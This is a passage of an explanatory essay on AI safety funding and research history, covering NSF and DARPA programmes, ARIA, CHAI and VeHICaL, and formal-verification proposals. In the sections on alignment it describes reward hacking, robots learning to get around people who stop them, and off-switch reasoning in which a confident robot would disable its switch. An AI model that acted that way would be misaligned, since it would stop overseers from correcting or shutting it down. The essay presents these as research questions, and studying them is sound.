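| Main method | Projects | Universities (lead listed first) |
|---|---|---|
| Control and supervision while the system runs | 3 | Princeton; Illinois with South Carolina; Pennsylvania with Berkeley |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
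| Verification | 2 | Nebraska with Augusta; UCLA with Illinois |
| Coping with unfamiliar data or conditions | 2 | Wisconsin; Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
| Stress testing | 1 | Virginia |
| Theory of generative AI | 1 | Harvard |

Eight of the 11 projects relied mainly on control, safe reinforcement learning, verification or stress testing, all of which public funders had supported before 2023. The Illinois team called its design "Data-enabled Simplex", after Simplex, an older arrangement in which a simple backup takes over from an advanced controller. The Virginia team planned to search for rare but realistic scenes in which self-driving software fails, and then to improve the software, much as the VeHICaL researchers had done with simulated traffic cones. The hazards in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* are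 collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians.

Only two projects concerned generative AI. The Harvard researchers wanted mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would behave as intended. The team from UCLA and Illinois planned to verify programs that generate sequences, and only their summary mentioned aligning AI with human values.

At least two first-round investigators held earlier NSF awards for closely related work. Madhur Behl of Virginia had one for safe and agile autonomous systems, and Weiming Xiang of Augusta had one for trustworthy upgrades to systems that rely on machine learning. Judging by their award numbers, the proposals date from about 2020 and 2021. Both awards appear in a list of posters, published by CPS-VO, from a meeting of the cyber-physical systems programme. The list covers only people who presented at that meeting, so other investigators may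 also have held related awards.

According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the investigators across both rounds of the programme came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The programme's name also had a close predecessor. CPS-VO's *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems* describes a project led by Mario Sznaier, with an award number from about 2020, on verifiable systems that adapt to unfamiliar situations.

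### What ChatGPT can and cannot explain

NSF published the call 89 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but ChatGPT may not have prompted it. The person who announced the call to alignment researchers wrote that it followed "a year of negotiation", which would mean talks began around February 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT's release.

That remark is one person's recollection rather than an official record, but it would have to be off by about nine months for the talks to have begun after ChatGPT's release. Three months would also have been very little time for a government agency to agree a joint programme with outside funders, write the rules and publish them, so ChatGPT almost certainly did not prompt the programme.

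Earlier language models may have contributed. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and NSF opened the call by noting that AI systems were rapidly growing in size and gaining new capabilities. It also accepted research on general-purpose learned systems that developers might later adapt to many uses. But it did not mention chatbots or language models in the programme description.

ChatGPT had more time to influence the proposals, which were due on 26 May 2023, almost six months after its release. The Harvard project's title refers to generative AI, so the project was probably at least partly a response to the new systems. By the time NSF announced the awards, it was describing the whole programme as covering "autonomous and generative AI technologies".

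Universities also referred to ChatGPT when explaining older kinds of research. The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, which studies robotics, introduced its two NSF awards by discussing errors and plagiarism involving text-generating tools. One project was about safe reinforcement learning and the other about control in unknown environments, but a reader could reasonably have thought that NSF was funding the laboratory to fix chatbots.

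### A second round, then no direct successor

The second deadline was 16 January 2024, and researchers started work on some of the winning projects that October. One was a Purdue University project, listed by CPS-VO, on testing and repairing the software of self-driving vehicles in near-collisions. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received another award, worth $400,000. His method uses a learned model to predict how well a safe policy will work, then uses that prediction to adjust the machine's actions.

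A third award probably came from the same round. *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024) describes a grant of $800,000, the maximum for a smaller project in the 2023 call, from NSF's "AI-Safety program". Graph neural networks learn from connected data, such as payments between bank accounts. The Illinois team wanted these networks to keep working when the training data contain errors or fraudsters change their behaviour.

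Vamvoudakis's abstract borrows heavily from NSF's call. One 31-word sentence in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, about the limits of ordinary testing, matches the call except that "complex" replaces "high-stakes". The abstract also repeats the call's phrases about extreme events and high confidence. But the tools he names are control theory, multi-agent systems and formal methods.

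NSF has since archived the programme. Its page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists neither a total for the second round nor a successor. If NSF kept to its original budget, the second round was worth about $9 million to $10 million.

The investigators met in Philadelphia on 26 February 2025 at a workshop that was also meant "to broaden the scope" of the programme, according to *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center. The organisers invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing, which the existing awards had covered less well.

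Participants distinguished three definitions of safety, which concern a system's state, its attackers and the people who deal with it. Control engineers use the first, which might require, for instance, that a drone never hit the ceiling. The second would bring back the research on attackers that the 2023 call had excluded. Under the third, a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons could be unsafe, because nobody would know when to trust it.

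The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* also argues for public funding on the grounds that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to profit from. The workshop's participants stood to gain from more funding, but the argument fits NSF's decision not to fund work on accuracy.

### Safety inside the older programmes

NSF's cyber-physical systems programme continued alongside the new one. The CPS-VO poster list has 133 entries, most of them for projects with award numbers from 2020 onwards. Nine titles, about 7%, contain "safety", compared with about 5% in the early list of 117 projects. This difference could be due to chance.

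The number of projects about learning changed far more. Only three titles in the early list mention learning, and none of those mention safety. In the newer list, about a fifth of the titles mention learning, and five combine it with "safe" or "safety". Three of the five have award numbers from 2022 or earlier, so researchers probably proposed them before ChatGPT. A few projects appear twice in the newer list, and neither list is complete, but the increase in learning projects is too large for those problems to explain.

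More recent awards continue in the same direction. CPS-VO's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a University of Florida project that runs from June 2025 to May 2030. Its researchers want to identify the assumptions behind a system's guarantees, check whether those assumptions hold, and help the system recover when they fail. This is close to the "conditional evidence" that Neema proposed for DARPA in 2017. A $600,000 verification project began at the University of Colorado Boulder in June 2026. NSF recorded it under both cyber-physical systems and artificial intelligence, so adding the two programmes' totals together would count the award twice.

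### Awards that name alignment

Two NSF awards from 2025 have "alignment" in their titles, but they use it differently.

The first, NSF's *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*, gives Yorie Nakahira of Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 from July 2025 to June 2030. Its aims include working out which actions people perceive as risky, even when they give little feedback, and accounting for how people adapt to machines. For example, if a delivery robot always stops for anyone who steps in front of it, people may learn to push past it or block its path for fun.

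Much of this resembles VeHICaL, whose researchers had already taught robots to stay as far from obstacles as a supervisor considered safe. "Alignment" here is largely a new name for existing work in control, although the planned guarantees would have to hold over much longer interactions.

The second, NSF's *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, gives Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst $599,969 from September 2025 to August 2028. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models and robots. People compare pairs of results, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Niekum objects that developers make strong assumptions about what those preferences mean.

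Suppose a person watches two short videos of the parcel robot. In the first, it delivers one parcel and turns into a dead end. In the second, it has delivered nothing yet but is taking the right road to five customers. Someone who judges the deliveries so far will choose the first video, while someone who judges the robot's decisions will choose the second. If the training program is built on the wrong assumption about how people choose, it will learn the wrong goal even from sincere answers.

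This project is alignment research in the usual sense, but NSF funded it through its established Robust Intelligence programme. The VeHICaL team had also published work on learning from preferences in 2018. A single award is not enough to tell whether language models created the opportunity for this project or only gave an existing research question a more prominent use.

Other awards are easier to link to language models. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform that lets academics examine the internal computations of large models, which they could not do before. The grant is worth almost as much as all 11 in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, though it also supports research on how AI affects society. University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a smaller project, with New York University, on benchmarks to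 help guarantee that language models are accurate and robust.

### Proofs in Europe

In Europe, the ERC has continued to support the verification of neural networks. Researchers on one project described by CORDIS want to build faster verification algorithms, simplify large networks while keeping proofs valid, and apply the results to robots and aircraft. The applicants present the work as a contribution to AI safety, but it has the same funder and central method as Kwiatkowska's FUN2MODEL, and the two projects' aims overlap heavily.

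A newer British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Zeroth Research, a non-profit in Birmingham, reports £1,168,007 in ARIA funding in *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, a fundraising page on Manifund. The team wants to develop software that produces and checks proofs about cyber-physical systems whose behaviour is partly random.

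One kind of certificate in the group's earlier work is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. Suppose a function V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average as the system moves. Then

probability of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ V(starting state).

If a function V is never negative, never rises on average, and is at least 1 when the system fails, then its starting value limits the risk of failure. When V starts at 0.02, the risk is at most 2%, because a risk of 5%, for example, would raise V's average to at least 0.05. The 2007 work on barrier certificates already provided this kind of bound. Zeroth's researchers plan to use neural networks to find such functions for much larger systems, so ARIA is a new funder of an older line of research.

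One grant is only part of British spending, since ARIA supports other teams and the government's AI Security Institute also funds outside research. Awarded money can also arrive late. The Zeroth team was looking for extra money partly because payments on two of its existing projects were overdue.

### AI Forge

In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attackers. DARPA was to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body for AI standards and testing. DARPA (2026) presented AI Forge as the response. AI Forge aims to make it less risky for leading AI companies to invest in these problems.

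University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* gives the official definition of control. Under this definition, researchers should provide verifiable evidence that today's models behave within set limits, and lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". This second goal is much closer to the confinement and self-monitoring in the 2016 national plan than to the control of a car or a pendulum.

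AI Forge differs from the 2023 programme in several other ways.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Safe systems that learn | AI for national security |
| Defence against attackers | Out of scope | One of three themes |
| Project length | Up to three or four years | 12 months |
| Maximum per project | $1.5 million | $1.5 million in the first cycle |
| Choice of topics | Researchers, within one broad call | Researchers, from a published list of challenges |

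The largest projects could therefore spend up to four times as much per year under AI Forge, not counting cloud computing. The shorter period may suit language models, which change quickly, but it would be difficult to train a doctoral student or develop a new theory in 12 months. NSF plans to revisit the challenges every six months.

DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to a request for information about what universities could do. The organisers also advertised to people already worried about advanced AI by posting *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on the forum LessWrong. But in August 2026 GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the programme's research forum, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The $1.5 million limit is per project, not a budget for the whole programme, so AI Forge cannot yet count as money awarded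 for safety research.

### New money or new names?

| Programme or award | Amount | Status | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | $10.9 million | Awarded in 2023 | Some new money, mostly established methods |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, second round | About $9–10 million planned | Awards made in 2024 | The same |
| Northeastern's language model platform | $9 million | Award announced | New subject |
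| Nakahira, human misalignment in control | $500,000 | Began in 2025 | Largely a new name |
| Niekum, human preferences | $599,969 | Began in 2025 | Unclear |
| Zeroth Research, proof certificates | £1.17 million | Award reported by the recipient | New funder, established method |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project | No active projects in August 2026 | New plans, no awards yet |

Open Philanthropy's $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was new money for NSF because it came from outside the government. The other $15 million planned for the programme may also have been new, or NSF's computing divisions may have taken it from their general competitions.

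Even in the second case, spending on safety could have grown. If about 6% of the general money would have gone to robustness and safety, as in the awards FAS studied from 2018 to 2022, moving $15 million would have taken about $0.9 million from safety research in those competitions, for a net gain of about $14.1 million. But many of the winners already worked on safe control and verification. If all of them would have won general grants for the same projects anyway, NSF's own $15 million funded no additional safety research and only gave the projects a shared name and an annual meeting.

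## Is alignment a continuation of this research or a separate field?

In most of the research described so far, an engineer specifies what a system must do, builds a model of the system, and proves that the model meets the specification. Alignment researchers ask whether the specification captures what people want, and whether a system that learned its behaviour is really pursuing it. The problems are different, but researchers have often used the same mathematics for both, and some people at Berkeley worked on both at the same time.

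### A safe robot in front of a fire exit

Suppose engineers prove that a warehouse robot never moves to within two metres of a person. When the aisles are busy, the robot waits in the emptiest place it can find, a recess in front of a fire exit. One day the alarm goes off and the workers run to the exit. The robot can't leave without moving towards them, so the safety rule keeps it there, blocking the exit. The proof is still correct, because the robot has not broken the rule.

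The engineers can add a rule that the robot must never stop in front of an exit, and prove that the robot follows it. The robot might then wait in front of a fire extinguisher. The engineers can verify each rule once somebody has thought of it, but the proofs don't help anyone think of the next one. Validation can in principle catch missing rules, since a fire officer who reviewed the specification would probably have asked about exits. But alignment researchers worry about machines that will meet too many situations for any reviewer to anticipate, so many of them want the machine itself to work out what people would want.

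Learning adds another problem, because a robot can learn the wrong rule even when the engineers penalize the right thing. Suppose they train it with a penalty for blocking exits, and every exit in the training warehouses has a green sign. The robot may learn to avoid green signs, and then block an exit with a red one. Verification could catch this fault if the engineers could define an exit in terms of camera images, which is about as hard as defining a pedestrian.

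### Learning what somebody wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal definition of the alignment problem. It started from inverse reinforcement learning, which the VeHICaL team used to predict drivers' behaviour, and identified two flaws in that method. A robot that infers someone's goals from their behaviour and adopts them might, for example, end up wanting coffee for itself. People who do a task efficiently are also often poor teachers, because they leave out useful information, such as where the spare coffee is.

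In the new version, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. To do well, the robot has to learn what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it.

In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially considers every value equally likely.

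| | Person makes | Robot infers | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person ignores the robot | Two paperclips, worth 1.04 | θ is above 0.5, and 0.75 on average | 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 | 47.84 |
| Person teaches the robot | One of each, worth 1 | θ is close to 0.5 | 50 of each, worth 50 | 51 |

The person loses 0.04 by making one of each but gains 3.2 from the robot's better choice. This works only if the robot expects the person to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that efficient demonstrations are not, in general, the best way to show a robot what to do.

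The designers still have to specify which preferences are possible and how people's actions reveal them. The robot in this example can weigh paperclips against staples, but it can't discover that the person would prefer a clear fire exit. The method also depends on older mathematics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a standard but difficult problem of planning under uncertainty.

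### What "Concrete Problems" took from older research

Amodei and colleagues published their list of five safety problems in the same month. They illustrated each one with an office cleaning robot and discussed earlier research that might help.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Older research they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase to clean faster | Reachability analysis and robust planning |
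| Reward hacking | Cover up messes so that it can't see them | Theories of agents that tamper with their rewards; formal verification as one safeguard |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone because nobody can check every item | Learning from partly labelled data |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | Moldovan and Abbeel's work, SafeMDP and safe Bayesian optimisation |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | Statistics, econometrics and reachability analysis |

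Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems and reported much less earlier work on wrong objectives. This may be partly because of how they classified earlier work. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper is about a planner's side effects, but Amodei and colleagues mentioned it only in their closing survey, as a call to formalise Asimov's law, and not among the possible ways to prevent side effects.

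The two papers do take different approaches. Weld and Etzioni had the user list the conditions that a planner must not disturb. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every disruption, and considered a general penalty for changing the world. If the penalty measures the difference from the starting state, a robot will also try to stop people from changing anything, so they suggested comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" can be hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage. A robot already parked in front of a fire exit would also receive no penalty for staying there.

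For new situations, they turned to reachability analysis, in which a system may pursue its task only while a known cautious policy can still bring it back to safety. The cautious policy is similar to the backup controller in the Simplex arrangement. Claire Tomlin co-wrote both of the reachability papers they cited, and Shankar Sastry co-wrote one. A few months later, both became co-investigators on VeHICaL.

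Amodei and colleagues used the control literature, but they listed researchers on cyber-physical systems as one of several other communities, alongside "futurists" concerned about superintelligence. They praised a project that had formally verified an aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that this community had done little on modern machine learning, where formal verification was often not feasible. They seem to have regarded control engineering as a related field rather than the origin of their own.

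### The case for one long tradition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering long practised in aviation, medicine and other fields. In November 2023, they searched two large databases of academic papers for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383.

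The most common risk in these papers was noisy or unusual data, a familiar problem in reliability engineering. Other large groups dealt with monitoring, specifications and control. The smallest of the eight categories contained research on agents that modify themselves, bypass their reward signals or resist correction, along with papers on human extinction. About 10% of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, some using Lyapunov functions, as Perkins and Barto did in 2002.

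If this view is right, separating alignment from older research is a mistake. It may keep engineers who doubt predictions of catastrophe out of AI safety, and newcomers may spend years rediscovering known methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still want researchers to study extreme risks, but they don't think those risks should define the field.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method favours this conclusion, however. A search for "robust" finds many papers on ordinary statistical reliability, while a search of academic databases misses work that appeared only on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They acknowledge this gap and added some influential preprints to reduce it. Their results are good evidence that the academic literature on AI safety is broad, but weaker evidence about where alignment came from, since two groups can study similar problems without learning from each other.

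### The case for a separate origin

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh oppose the view that concern about human extinction is a defining feature of AI safety. They cite Ahmed and colleagues' *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* among the works that present the field this way. They link this concern to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

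The early grants support this account. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy to 37 researchers. Some of the projects had no close counterpart among the older public awards. One team planned to build simple models of "corrigible" agents, which would not resist attempts to correct their goals. Another studied how an agent could trust a more capable version of itself, given that a sufficiently powerful proof system cannot prove its own consistency.

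Other projects in the same programme resembled ordinary research on AI planning. One project proposed to give planning programs a way to recognise harmful side effects, which was also Weld and Etzioni's aim. The programme also supported researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, who objected that proofs about self-improving machines depend on idealised assumptions and proposed testing each small change against experience instead.

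The programme also gave Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, $342,727 for a project on value alignment. The project was to develop a cooperative form of inverse reinforcement learning, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016). The paperclip game was one of the results. Russell's group also studied whether a robot would let someone switch it off, a question that makes little sense for simpler machinery such as a car's brakes.

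Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it announces the plan and lets the owner switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is 7, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, and if the owner might switch it off by mistake, it does better to disable the switch. This reasoning depends on the owner being able to recognise a bad plan and on the robot being uncertain about the right things.

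In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It hoped the centre would help with "establishing AI safety research as a field", make the subject easier to enter and give it a place within mainstream AI. Open Philanthropy evidently didn't think the field existed yet, but it was deciding where its own money would matter most and may have overlooked research under other names.

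Public and private funding were also less separate than the grant suggests. Russell already had about $280,000 from DARPA and had applied to NSF for a further $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for NSF's decision, which was at least several months away. CHAI therefore started with private money partly because of timing, and its origin does not show that public funders had rejected the idea.

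### Two projects on one campus

VeHICaL began at Berkeley in September 2016, shortly after Open Philanthropy recommended the CHAI grant. The two awards were similar in size.

| | CHAI | VeHICaL |
|---|---|---|
| Main funder | Open Philanthropy | NSF |
| Award | $5.6 million over five years | $4.6 million over five years |
| Starting problem | Machines may pursue the wrong objectives | Engineers design controllers and human interfaces separately |
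| Intended result | Ways to learn human values, and a new academic field | Provable guarantees for machines with human operators |
| Examples of research topics | Learning values from text and video; terms such as "health" and "death" | Sharing control between driver and car; privacy; testing drones |

Someone reading only these descriptions would conclude that the projects belonged to different fields. The VeHICaL abstract (CPS-VO, 2018) does not contain the words "alignment" or "safety", although the TerraSwarm Research Center described safety as one of the project's goals.

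The people and the research overlapped much more. Tom Griffiths, who studies human reasoning, joined both projects. Anca Dragan, one of Russell's colleagues at CHAI, also wrote papers with the VeHICaL team, including two that appear in CPS-VO's bibliography. One of these, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), is about learning how a person would like a machine to behave. Sadigh and colleagues explained that people often find it difficult to demonstrate a movement with a complicated robot arm, or to say how many points the movement deserves. This is alignment research, though it isn't called that, and the paper lists the number of an NSF award for cyber-physical systems.

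Alignment papers had mixed funding too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged DARPA and an NSF fellowship as well as CHAI and the Future of Life Institute. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), on inferring what designers meant from the reward they wrote, acknowledges the US Air Force's research office, an NSF fellowship and three private or privately funded sources. A fellowship supports a student, so it does not show that NSF chose to fund alignment. A project grant is better evidence, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists one from NSF's robotics programme alongside money from Open Philanthropy.

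These links support a third view, that two groups with different origins grew closer. Berkeley is a favourable case for this view because people on one campus meet easily and both projects needed experts on human behaviour. The same comparison at a university with no robotics group might give a very different result.

### A private proposal, read like an award abstract

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,450,016 for a four-year project by Dragan and Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, each would spend about a fifth of their time on it, with help from four graduate students. Their proposal is longer than an NSF abstract and is addressed to a private donor, but both are written to justify a grant.

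*An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, by Levine and Dragan, used the donor's vocabulary. It began with long-term safety and mentioned a future "superintelligent agent", then turned to real robots that grasp objects and make deliveries. In a section entitled "Fit with Priorities", Levine and Dragan stated that the research met the programme's priorities. As in public applications, using the funder's language is weak evidence of a change of direction. Levine and Dragan planned to build on robot learning that was already under way.

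In one experiment, a robot would have to deliver a container of liquid, and emptying it first would make the job easier but pointless. In another, people would physically stop or guide a robot, and the researchers would see whether it learned to get around them. They had already noticed that one robot favored picking up rubber erasers because it had found a way to grasp them early in training. They also wanted to find problems that nobody had yet described.

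Here the proposal differs from much of the public research described earlier. In its 2023 call, NSF required applicants to define safety precisely before they started, and the VeHICaL researchers promised provable guarantees in their abstract. Levine and Dragan promised no proofs and treated the discovery of bad objectives as the result. Yet they cited the cooperative game, the off-switch study, and a VeHICaL-era paper that Dragan wrote with Sastry and VeHICaL's leader, Sanjit Seshia.

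The evidence suggests that alignment began with partly separate questions and donors but drew heavily on older research. The link is clearest in safe exploration, where Amodei and colleagues cited Moldovan and Abbeel, and much less clear for self-modifying agents or off switches. Alignment's terms and aims later spread to older fields, as when NSF funded control research with "misalignment" in its title.

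### Can guarantees reach advanced AI?

Some researchers now want to apply formal verification to the problems that alignment researchers worry about. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that advanced systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Russell and Seshia were co-authors, and David Dalrymple worked at ARIA, the British agency that runs Safeguarded AI.

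A guarantee of this kind has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" to mean the most important requirements in general, rather than in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense. They also accept a bound on the probability of failure when an absolute proof is impossible.

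Writing the specification raises the alignment problem again. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means having none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The two-metre rule would be level 3, a hand-written specification of a limited property. They suggest starting with similarly narrow tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For broader goals, they accept that even unlimited data may not identify a person's reward function, and that a convenient measure of harm may become unreliable once a machine optimises for it.

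Finding the proof may be easier than modeling the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that a powerful AI could find the proof, and that people would need to understand only the specification and the proof-checking program, which might be a few hundred lines long. Progress in automated mathematics since then has made this more plausible, but better provers don't improve the model of the world that a proof relies on.

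Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will do so in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the warehouse robot makes one decision per second and ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% after 1,000 decisions but only 37% after 10,000, which takes less than three hours. To guarantee 99% over a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. The robot may do much better than the guarantee, since many errors in the model would be harmless, but the proof would not establish that.

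Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally checked the design of an onboard landing system, but no proof covered the landing itself. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal" cell, which is far simpler than a human one. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the biological knowledge that some proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

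Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. For human behaviour, they suggested proving safety for a range of possible actions instead of predicting one. If a worker can walk at two metres per second in any direction and the robot takes a second to stop, the engineers can add two metres to the required distance. This stronger guarantee makes the robot less useful, since it might no longer be able to use a narrow aisle.

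Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every route to harm, not just the one a dangerous plan needs to succeed. People might also be unable to check the system's own model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against clarity.

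*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more recent objection, a limit on what any sound formal verification system can prove, however much computing power it has. This is because a fixed set of axioms and rules can prove only so much about individual cases that contain far more information than it does. Kolmogorov complexity measures this information as the length of the shortest program that can produce a given object. The limit would matter most to someone who wanted to certify every safe system. Developers could still design systems that are easy to verify and reject those they cannot prove safe, as engineers already do with some critical software.

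That would probably mean giving up some capability, so the dispute is also about policy. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks building such tools instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. In another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds, much as regulators require evidence about the risks of a drug. Such a law, if enforceable, would reduce the competitive disadvantage because companies could no longer sell unverified systems, but it would not help them work out how to model a human body.
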